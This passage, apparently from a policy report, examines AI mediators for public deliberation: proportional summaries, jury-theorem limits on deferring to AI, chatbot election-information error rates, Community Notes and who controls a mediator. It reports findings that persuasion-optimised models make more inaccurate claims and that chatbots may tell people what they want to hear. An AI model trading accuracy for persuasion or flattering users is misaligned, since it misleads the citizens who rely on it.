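Giving each view space in proportion to its support is neutral between participants. This suits a council that wants to know how opinion divides, but it works badly when numbers are easy to inflate. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency, found that about a third of the comments it matched to particular requirements belonged to clusters of near-identical form letters. Those letters may express sincere views, but a campaign that supplies the text can make one argument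 look like thousands of independent ones.

Coverage comes closer to neutrality between positions. It also fits American rulemaking. *DOCKET* (2026) notes that the law invites "data, views, or arguments" from anyone and requires agencies to answer the significant ones. Another reason for coverage, given in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), is that an inclusive summary shows more participants that their input counted.

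However, researchers often define coverage by people instead of arguments. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a version in which the ideas on a list are chosen so that as many participants as possible approve of at least one. If the list has room for two ideas, one for the supporters and one for the opponents would cover eleven of the twelve residents but leave out the access question. A summary that covers arguments would include it, but someone must decide which arguments are distinct. For example, "Disabled people need access" could have its own heading or go unmentioned under "transport concerns".

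Giving extra weight to the people most affected is closest to the facilitative aim. It also needs the most judgement because, as with votes on a group statement, someone has to decide whose stakes are higher. The system would have to infer this from a few lines of text or ask people about their circumstances, which some would rather not disclose and others might exaggerate.

For a public consultation, the best default is probably to list every distinct argument once, with the number of people who made it, and to count form letters separately. The council would then see the argument about access and know that only one person raised it. Staff could mark arguments that involve a serious loss and explain why they marked them, so that readers can disagree with the staff's judgment.

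### Five statements for 100 people

Fish and colleagues developed a more formal approach to proportion, called generative social choice. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Their method produces a short list of statements that may contradict one another, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed to produce one text that everyone can accept.

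If *n* people share a list of *k* statements, a group of *n/k* people is large enough to deserve one. With 100 people and five statements, that means 20 people. Suppose 60 residents want a full closure, 20 want to keep the centre open to cars, and 20 care above all about access for disabled people. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly. The method judges a statement by the least satisfied of those 20.
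2. It puts the best statement on the list and sets those 20 people aside.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

If each camp is cohesive, the supporters of closure get three statements and the other two camps get one each. The three statements for closure might give different reasons or be almost identical.

The method aims for a condition called balanced justified representation. It matches each statement to an equal share of the people, here 20. The list fails if at least 20 people are all matched to statements they rate below a certain level, when they would all rate some other single statement at or above that level. This protects a group from being ignored completely, but it does not guarantee every member a good match, because one satisfied member is enough to meet the condition for that group.

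It also gives no guarantee to smaller groups. One resident in twelve is about eight in 100, too few to guarantee a place on a list of five. A group that size would need a list of at least 13, because 100 divided by 13 is just under eight. The length of the list therefore determines how small a minority can be and still have a claim to appear.

Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents to write about their views and used GPT-4o both to draft statements and to predict how each person would rate them. On a scale from 0 to 6, the predictions were off by 0.93 on average. Three of the five resulting statements clearly favoured abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

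A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. They compared this list of statements with one that GPT-4o had written directly from everyone's answers.

| Rating of the matched statement | Generative social choice | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Captures my view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
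| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The 84% is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it helped that people were matched to statements using their actual ratings, and the simple prompt did nearly as well. A clearer advantage of the formal method is that it defines failure. For its list, the researchers found at most five people who would all have been better represented by the same statement from the other list, compared with nine for GPT-4o's list. Both are well short of the 20 that would break the rule, though the researchers could check only the statements they had.

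Representation is harder to guarantee when a model cannot read everyone's answers at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model only reads batches slightly smaller than *n/k*, no method can guarantee a representative list in the worst case, because some niche statement may look as popular within each batch as one with wide support. Real opinions are probably more orderly than in the worst case, and if they are, random samples suffice with high probability, even for a whole country. For important decisions, the researchers would also let participants vote on the list alongside one another's statements, and adopt the list only if the vote revealed no group that it had ignored.

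Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's 2025 sequel, which has the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. For example, if nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would cover everybody but badly mislead a reader about the numbers, so their rule gives the majority nine-tenths of the words. The original proof assumed the model's answers were perfect, whereas the new guarantee weakens gradually when the model makes mistakes. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis deliberation about improving a city, the new system outperformed four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

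Related mathematics can check a summary written by another system. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) used an older summarising algorithm to select ten of 75 comments from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The selection seemed unbalanced across topics such as transport and education, and two of the paper's measures detected the imbalance.

### Reporting that nobody agreed

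A list of conflicting statements shows where people stand but not why they failed to agree. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) treats failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Its system creates characters with different backgrounds and values, has language models argue for each one, and maps which arguments attack which. If nobody answers an objection, the system treats it as conceded. The final report tells policymakers whom a proposal would affect, how it scores on measures such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and the reasons behind each position.

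That rule about objections would suit the access question, which people could easily overlook in a busy meeting. But all of KITA AI's deliberators are simulated, so they include a wheelchair user only if a designer or a model creates one. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that later stages cannot recover a perspective that was left out, and say that the results should not count as a consultation with the population.

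Other evidence supports that warning. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), between 35% and 50% of simulated citizens changed their position over three rounds of respectful discussion. But on six of seven questions, the groups reached similar final positions whether they had started all in favour, all against or evenly split. A council could use such a simulation before a consultation to look for objections it had not considered, and then ask real residents about them. The simulation's method of reporting disagreement could also work with real comments.

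### Which voices do AI summaries lose?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise opinions that Americans had written about ten public questions. Another 4,500 people rated sample summaries, and the researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a particular opinion. The 18 models' overall scores, which also covered neutrality, informativeness and usefulness for policy, were all between 0.55 and 0.62. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, but levelled off at about 100.

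The researchers then collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined a minority as either people who thought most Americans disagreed with them or people whose opinions a text-comparison method identified as unusual. The summaries represented both groups less well. For people who felt they were in a minority, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For people with unusual opinions, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers divided people at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

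The two groups hardly overlapped, which suggests that summaries leave out at least two kinds of contribution. People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly or described something personal, such as using AI to talk about post-traumatic stress. The unusual opinions often came from people who did not realise their reasoning was rare. The access question could belong to either group.

These gaps are small, and the measure is imperfect. The scoring model's ratings correlated with those of individual people at about 0.48, which is moderate, though higher than for any general-purpose model. The scoring model may also recognise common opinions in a summary more easily than rare ones, which could explain part of the gaps. The study included no summaries by human analysts, so it cannot show whether people would have done better.

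Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, examined the earlier step of sorting comments into themes. They gave four models 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93% to 96% accuracy, but seldom agreed on its main argument. A list of 17 categories drawn up by experts helped only partly.

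| How the four models classified a comment | Free choice of theme | Experts' categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

A convenience store worker wrote that fixed stocking requirements would leave perishable food to spoil. One model classified the comment under "inventory waste", and others classified it under the burden on small businesses. Both labels are reasonable, but an official who reads only the totals would get a different idea of the problem depending on the model. This is a difficulty for any summary meant to cover every distinct argument, because the choice of model affects which arguments count as distinct. Testing whether a model accurately reports support and opposition would not detect these differences.

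Najera and colleagues also asked one person to label 40 of the comments, then to reconsider after seeing the models' labels. The annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones expressed an idea that none of the models had originally suggested. In one case, a dietetics intern in rural Wisconsin described families who depend on small local shops. The models' labels concerned access and nutrition, including "Improves participant nutrition", but the annotator thought the letter warned that the rule would make food insecurity worse. Because there was only one annotator, the study cannot establish whose reading was better, but it shows that a person can notice things that four models miss.

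Direct comparisons with human analysts are more common in other fields. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found nine themes, while two versions of GPT-4o each found six and missed a third of the human themes. The human analysis focused more on emotional distress and personal context, and the models' output focused more on systems and procedures. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a robotics study, similarly found that models tended to paraphrase what people said, and that their agreement with human analysts fell as the themes became more abstract.

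*DOCKET* found a related pattern in comments that language models wrote themselves. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but 16% of those in human comments, while claims from personal experience almost disappeared, at 0.8%. Writing a comment is a different task from summarising one, and the other two studies covered mental health research and robotics rather than public consultation. But all three suggest that models favour procedure or surface wording over lived experience, the kind of contribution that Young and Sanders feared deliberation would undervalue. If residents use one model to write their comments and the council uses another to summarise them, either model could leave out the account of a difficult trip to the pharmacy.

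### How governments use these tools

The OECD study of 50 uses of AI, done with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, includes several systems for analysing public input. The researchers found their cases through desk research and warn that the findings may not apply to other uses of AI in participation.

In 2024, Cambridge, England, consulted residents on a design code, a set of rules for how the city's northern neighbourhoods may develop. Residents answered an online survey and attached suggestions to places on a map. The council then drafted five principles and invited comments on them. It used GoVocal's Insights tool to analyse the contributions and produce a report, and its consultation team estimated that this halved the time spent analysing written comments. That estimate does not measure whether the report missed anything, but the second round let residents check whether the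 principles had left out their concerns.

Madrid tried to help participants rather than officials. Its participation platform, Decide Madrid, can overwhelm people with proposals. In a 2021 experiment, language software suggested proposals that matched people's interests, grouped citizens with similar interests and summarised the comments under each proposal. People felt less overloaded and interacted more with one another, although the summaries still needed work. This design has a drawback for deliberation, because someone who sees mainly proposals that match their interests may never come across the access problem.

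In 2024 France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council adopted Panoramic.AI, an AI tool that lets anyone ask questions in ordinary language about the country's citizens' convention on the end of life. The tool refers users to videos and written records of the sessions, so they can check its answers against what members said.

A town council could do something similar by publishing the comments, with names removed, and linking each one to the summary sentence that covers it, if there is one. No resident would have to check all 1,200. The person who asked about the pharmacy could look up their own comment, see that no sentence covers it, and tell the council before it votes.

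## Should an AI mediator help a group reach the truth, and correct what is false?

A summary can represent all 1,200 residents faithfully and still repeat a falsehood that most of them believe. Polis and the Habermas Machine would not detect the falsehood, because both look for statements that people approve of. A truth-tracking mediator would try to correct it, by supplying facts or by improving the group's reasoning. But a group sometimes does worse when all its members listen to a well-informed adviser, and Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem explains why.

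### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority vote gives the right answer. His theorem, which Landemore uses in her defence of ordinary citizens' judgement, applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* is greater than one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so knowing whether one of them is right doesn't change the probability that the others are.

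For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. The total rises as voters join and approaches 1 in a very large group, because a few people's errors become less likely to decide the vote. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

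Suppose the eleven residents who have taken a side on the town-centre closure were to vote on a question of fact, such as whether the shops would lose trade. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the formula gives a 75.3% chance that the majority is right.

### When better-informed people make a worse decision

Now suppose a mediator that is right 70% of the time announces its answer before the vote. It is more reliable than any resident, so each has a good reason to adopt its answer. If all eleven do, each resident and the group as a whole will be right 70% of the time, because eleven copies of one opinion contain no more information than the original. Each resident will then be right more often than before, but the group will be right less often.

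People may also defer only sometimes. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, mentions a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If the mediator is the leader, the model gives these results for the eleven residents.

| Chance that a resident copies the mediator | Each resident is right | The majority is right |
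|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 75.3% |
| One in five | 62% | 76.2% |
| One in two | 65% | 71.5% |
| Always | 70% | 70% |

It helps if a few residents copy the mediator's answer, because their votes tip some close decisions the right way and the other residents can still outvote the mediator when it is wrong. When half of the residents copy it, the others can seldom outvote a wrong answer.

The residents would do better to treat the mediator's answer as evidence. The ideal weight for a source is proportional to the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 0.85 for the mediator (odds of 70 to 30) and 0.41 for a resident (60 to 40), so the mediator's answer should count as about two votes. If the residents voted on their own judgement and then added two votes for the mediator's answer, they would be right 79% of the time, as long as the mediator's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. This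 only works if they record their own judgement before they hear the mediator's.

Deferring completely to the mediator helps when the mediator is right more often than the group's majority, which is a higher standard than being right more often than its members. For eleven people who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, the threshold is 75.3%. It would be 64.8% for three such people, and 63.3% for eleven who were each right 55% of the time, so a mediator that is right 70% of the time would improve on both of these groups. On technical questions that most people get wrong, even a mediocre adviser would be right more often than the majority.

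Even without a mediator, real voters don't meet Condorcet's assumption of independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". A secret ballot doesn't make voters independent, because people who have never met may have read the same misleading article. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proved a version of the theorem for voters who share evidence and are competent on most questions but not all. In this version, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence supports the right answer.

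A mediator's briefing is shared evidence of this kind. If it misleads people on one question in ten, they will probably get those questions wrong, however many of them take part.

Discussion also makes people's judgements more alike, but this is no reason to stop people from discussing. *Jury Theorems* explains that people who deliberate share their sources, so each member has a wider range of things to consider, even though members differ somewhat less from one another. Deferring to a mediator gives people only one extra source, and they may stop using the others.

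### Helping a group without knowing the answer

People can't defer to a mediator's answer if it has none to give. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* tested such a mediator on 414 people in 138 groups of three. AI facilitation raised the share of groups that answered correctly from 32.6% to 56.5%.

Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as publications, and the correct candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members could see four of the attributes, and each could see two more that the others could not. The researchers arranged the ratings so that each member's information favoured a different candidate, which meant a group could identify the right one only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups often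 fail at it because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

The AI facilitator, built on GPT-5, had no access to the ratings and did not know which candidate was correct. It read the chat and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100:

- a summary, which scored higher when people were discussing several attributes at once
- a nudge, which scored higher when someone had gone quiet
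- a devil's advocate message, which scored higher when people agreed quickly without looking at alternatives

It sent the best of the three if the score exceeded 70. In some groups one facilitator wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private one.

| | No AI | Private AI for each member | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate (of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

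Groups without the AI did about as well as they would have by picking a candidate at random. The improvement with the AI is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 46 groups in each condition, its true size could be much smaller or larger. People revealed more of what only they knew when the group shared a facilitator. Private facilitators had no clear effect on this, but people who had them repeated commonly known facts roughly half as often.

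The way the researchers counted success may explain part of the gain. A group was correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and they earned a bonus if they did. Groups with an AI were also much more likely to reach a unanimous choice, whichever candidate they chose. In some groups, two members may have found the answer and the AI may have helped them win over the third. That is useful to a jury that needs a unanimous verdict, but it would not change the result of a majority vote.

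The study had no human facilitators for comparison. An earlier experiment by other researchers found that AI facilitation led people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. Which interventions the AI makes, and when, therefore probably matters.

### Why a political question is different

The same interventions could help the residents with their factual questions. One may know when the delivery vans come, another how many customers drive in from the villages, and a third which bus stops near the pharmacy. A mediator does not need to know any of this to notice that only two people have described how they get to the centre.

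But the researchers had decided in advance that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. If one member of a real hiring committee cares most about teaching and another about research, they can share every fact and still disagree. The same is true of the residents over clean air and trade. The researchers leave open whether such a facilitator helps when there is no correct answer.

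The hiring task was also simpler than politics because nobody had a personal stake in any candidate and all the private information was true. A mediator that encourages residents to share what only they know will sometimes bring out a claim like the one about shop takings falling by half. Playing devil's advocate is also riskier in the town-centre meeting. Arguing for a second candidate led people in the hiring task to look at the ratings again, but here the mediator would have to choose which option to defend, and that option would gain an extra advocate.

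None of this shows that political decisions cannot be correct. *Jury Theorems* points out that a decision on health spending depends on facts about what the money would achieve and on what people ought to value. The theorem needs only a standard of correctness that exists before the vote, whether that standard is part of the universe or something a society has constructed. Critics of Landemore doubt that many political questions have such a standard.

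Dietrich and Spiekermann think the more common problem is that the question is ambiguous. Some residents may vote on whether the closure would be good for the town, and others on whether it would suit them personally. A majority made up of answers to both questions is poor evidence about either. A mediator can help without knowing the answer to either question, by asking the group to agree on what it is voting on.

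### Changing false beliefs

Asking people for their sources and reasons may not expose a falsehood that nobody in the group has cause to doubt. Somebody would have to supply the correct information, and people would have to believe it.

The best-known evidence that an AI can correct false beliefs is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In their experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

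This challenged the view that facts make no difference to committed believers, although most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Unlike people in a meeting, participants talked privately with the AI, so they could change their minds without losing an argument in front of their neighbours. The researchers had also told the AI which way to persuade people, and could just as easily have chosen another direction.

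Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to move 76,977 British adults towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

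The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Presenting many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A mediator may therefore gain little by wording its message differently for each resident, and residents have more reason to worry about one that overwhelms everybody with claims.

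Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers used another AI model, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy was lower under the settings that persuaded people most.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
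| GPT-4.5 (second study) | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 (third study) | 72% | 82% |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, almost four times the average. Of those claims, 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. The models tested date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may make fewer errors, but the incentive to produce many facts would remain.

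Developers choosing an alignment target for a mediator should reward the accuracy of what it says and leave residents to decide whether it convinces them. Rewarding it whenever residents give up a false belief would reward persuasion, and when Hackenburg and colleagues selected open-source models' replies for persuasiveness, the models' accuracy fell. Residents may still learn from a mediator that is rewarded only for accuracy. In 2025 Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues reported that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet did.

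### How reliable are current chatbots?

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, several organisations tested chatbots on questions whose answers anyone could check. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the broadcaster NPR, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the story's figures. In October, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% of the answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

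If a mediator had an error rate of 13.9% and its errors were independent, it would have about a 78% chance of giving at least one wrong answer to ten questions in a meeting. But the rate varied widely by product. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used its developer interface for part of the test. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the ordinary website.

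When the researchers asked about criticisms that candidates' opponents had made, the chatbots tended to rely on less trustworthy sources. This is a bad sign for a mediator, since people are most likely to want a ruling on their opponents' claims.

An earlier and more detailed test found that AI models handled leading questions about elections much better than ordinary questions about voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The ordinary questions were about voting in ten states, and the leading questions contained false or misleading claims about elections. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. When asked leading questions, the models refuted most of the claims, and none affirmed them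 more than 4% of the time, though two models often hedged.

| Model | Accurate and complete answers to ordinary questions in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark | 61% |

The organisation chose states with recent or disputed changes to their rules, so these figures probably overstate the problem elsewhere. It also tested free versions, which are not the companies' strongest models. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, so a mediator in a bilingual town could leave speakers of one language worse informed than speakers of the other.

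A plausible explanation for the contrast between the two kinds of question is that fact-checkers have written a great deal about famous falsehoods, such as claims of widespread fraud in postal voting, and a model can draw on that work. A registration deadline in one state may appear on only one official page, which changed last month. Most factual claims in a town meeting are of the second kind. A model could probably refute a well-known myth about city planning, but the rents on the high street or the result of a trial closure in a nearby town would be much harder to check.

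Better sources can help. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT began in October to draw on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. A town could likewise give its mediator a file of local facts, such as delivery hours and parking counts, that both supporters and opponents of the closure had checked. If the file didn't cover a question, the mediator would say so instead of guessing.

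### Corrections that opponents accept

A mediator can also let participants correct one another and help them do it well. Tessler and colleagues suggest a "side-deliberation" in which members add context to one another's factual claims while an AI helps them find sources. They base the idea on Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts.

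Any registered contributor can propose a note, and others rate how helpful it is. A simple majority would let the larger political camp correct the smaller one, so X looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Its published formula predicts the rating that a person will give a note as the sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

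The system infers people's viewpoints from their ratings alone, by placing those who rate alike close together on a scale. The last part of the formula then accounts for support that comes from only one side. The remaining score measures the note's own helpfulness, and X generally shows a note if this score reaches 0.4.

Suppose two residents write notes on the claim that takings fell by half. Ratings run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5 overall. Supporters of the closure have a viewpoint of +1, and opponents have −1.

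| Note | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Another scare story from the parking lobby." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "A review of 33 schemes found no fall of this size, but eight clearly hurt trade." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first note has seven supporters and four opponents, so a simple average would give it 0.64, which might be enough to publish it. The formula gives it zero, because the note's viewpoint explains all of its support.

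Requiring opponents to agree on a note before it appears makes the correction harder to dismiss as partisan, and it gives note writers a reason to address the other side. But a false note can pass if both camps share the mistake, and a true one may never appear if accepting it would hurt one camp. Twelve people would also produce too few ratings for the system to work out anyone's viewpoint. A small group could use a simpler rule, such as requiring a majority among supporters and another among opponents.

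Most proposed notes fail to win enough agreement. De, Bakker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Supernotes* that 91% of the posts with at least one proposed note ended up showing none. To address this, they had a language model combine the notes proposed for a post into many new versions. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, then predicted which version people with different views would find most helpful. When participants compared these "supernotes" with the best existing notes on 100 posts, they preferred the supernotes 75% of the time. They also rated the supernotes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries, so the prediction step seems to matter as well as the writing.

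Like the Habermas Machine, this method selects for predicted approval, so it may favour a comfortable wording over a more accurate one. But it has an important advantage for corrections, because people supply the facts and the AI only combines them. If the AI keeps each note's sources, readers can check whether it has combined the notes faithfully.

### Using deliberative polls as a standard

A mediator that supplies facts will change some people's minds, and an observer needs a way to tell whether it has informed them or manipulated them. Judging by the direction of the change would require agreement on the right answer, which the group lacks. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the AI's influence with the opinion changes seen in deliberative polls, where people receive balanced briefings and discuss the issue. If the AI moves opinion in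 the same direction as the polls do, its influence is more likely to be legitimate.

To test the idea, the researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the one on climate and energy. About half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered subjects such as taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The researchers then asked 4,088 Americans to each talk with one of six models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of the proposals, and the others discussed travel. The researchers instructed the models to act as discussion partners, with no position to defend.

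About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, and this link was statistically significant for both the political questions and those about chatbots. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more enjoyable or convincing than others.

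The AI conversations did not, however, reduce polarisation as the original polls had. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale in the polls, but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). People's opinions had also moved closer together in the polls, but became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations. This increase was not clearly larger than among people who talked about travel.

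Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. A simpler possibility is that people in a private chat don't meet their opponents, as they would in a deliberative poll. If so, a mediator that works with a whole group might reduce polarisation even though these chatbots did not, but the experiment cannot show this.

People on both sides can accept this standard without knowing which way opinion will move, but it has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Somebody has to choose a deliberative poll's briefing material, and any slant in it becomes part of the standard. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. And an AI might know something important that the poll's participants never heard, in which case a different result could be an improvement.

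A match between the AI and the poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same correlation would appear whether both moved people through good arguments or through a bias that the models share with the people who wrote the briefings. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls. The comparison is more useful for spotting possible problems. If a mediator moved residents towards supporting the closure when similar groups with balanced briefings and no AI moved away from it, the organisers should find out why before using the mediator again.

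### When should a mediator correct a claim?

The case for correction is strongest when a group is about to rely on a specific factual claim that the evidence clearly contradicts. If the residents reject the closure because they wrongly think it would halve the shops' takings, their decision does not reflect what they value. Staying silent would respect the speaker but harm the people who have to live with the decision.

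But even an accurate mediator will often be wrong when it objects. Suppose residents make 100 factual claims, 80 of which are true, and the mediator judges each claim correctly 90% of the time. It will object to 18 of the 20 false claims, but also to 8 of the 80 true ones, so almost a third of its 26 objections will be mistaken. A mediator should therefore correct people less often than it disagrees with them. When it is unsure, it can ask how the speaker knows, which does little harm if the claim turns out to be true.

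A mediator will also find it hard to correct only facts. "Takings fell by half" is a factual claim, but "the closure would ruin the town centre" combines a prediction about trade with a view about what a town centre is for. Uneven evidence makes the problem worse. Researchers have studied retail turnover much more than what it is like for a disabled resident to lose a parking space near the pharmacy, so a mediator that comments wherever it has evidence will keep bringing the discussion back to shops. The mediator should split mixed claims, say which part the evidence concerns, and leave the rest to the residents.

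A mediator that applies the same standard to both sides may still correct one side more often. If the opponents make three false claims and the supporters make one, a fair mediator will look partisan, but correcting supporters more just to even the count would be false balance. The mediator can reduce suspicion by checking every figure the group relies on, whoever mentions it. In the town-centre meeting, it would also correct any supporter who said that closures always help shops, which the Danish review contradicts.

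The wording of a correction also matters. When de la Fuente and colleagues graded refutations, they reserved their highest category for answers that rejected the false claim, pointed to a reliable source and affirmed the values assumed to lie behind the question. A mediator that corrects the figure for shop takings could add that the traders' concern still deserves an answer, which gives the speaker a reason to keep talking. But a mediator can guess people's values wrongly, so it is safer to repeat a concern that someone has expressed.

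The hardest objection is that residents who come to trust the mediator may stop using their own judgement, even when their combined judgement is still more reliable than the mediator's, as the calculation with eleven voters shows. Citizens' assemblies limit this risk by hearing several experts who can contradict one another, whereas a group using a single AI may have no other source of expert advice.

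Having the mediator present its evidence last can protect some of that independence. The residents could first write down what they believe about each disputed fact and why. Each could then share what only they know, while the mediator asks questions and offers no answers. The mediator would then present the evidence, with its sources and its degree of confidence, and the residents could compare its answer with their own notes. If nine of them had independently reached a different conclusion, they should check the mediator's sources before changing their minds.

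## Who controls the mediator, and can participants challenge it?

Residents who check a mediator's sources see only those that someone chose to give it. Pettit's ideal of non-domination, which rules out unchecked power, therefore applies to the people who control the mediator as much as to the software.

### Who can steer the mediator?

| Who | By what means | Example from the town-centre meeting |
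|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, choice of raters, what training rewards | The system handles some residents' concerns badly because its raters did not share them |
| Organiser | Instructions, source material, counting rule | The briefing file leaves out the schemes that harmed trade |
| Council that commissions the meeting | The question, the budget, the use of the result | Residents discuss how to close the centre but never whether to |
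| Participants | Misstated views, text written to mislead the model | Someone who could accept a weekend closure claims to find it intolerable |

A developer can steer a group without meaning to. Tessler and colleagues report that DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine on data from 2,110 people on a British crowdsourcing platform, too few of them over 65. The machine did equally well with a sample that mirrored the population, but they say that only targeted tests could confirm that it does so for particular groups. Bakker and colleagues warned that its predecessor's statements might unduly reflect the views of the people they had sampled. If such a model misjudged why older residents drive to the pharmacy, those residents would keep seeing drafts that misrepresented their reasons and would have no way to find out why.

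An organiser can change a mediator's behaviour with one sentence in its prompt. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine highlight disagreement instead of consensus. The machine could therefore describe a group with the same five opinions as either united or divided.

The council's power lies mostly outside the meeting. *Democratic AI is Possible* ranks arrangements by how much power an authority hands over:

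- **Level 0:** the authority decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process informs the authority, which chooses the topic and interprets the result.
- **Level 2:** the process produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** the decision is binding.
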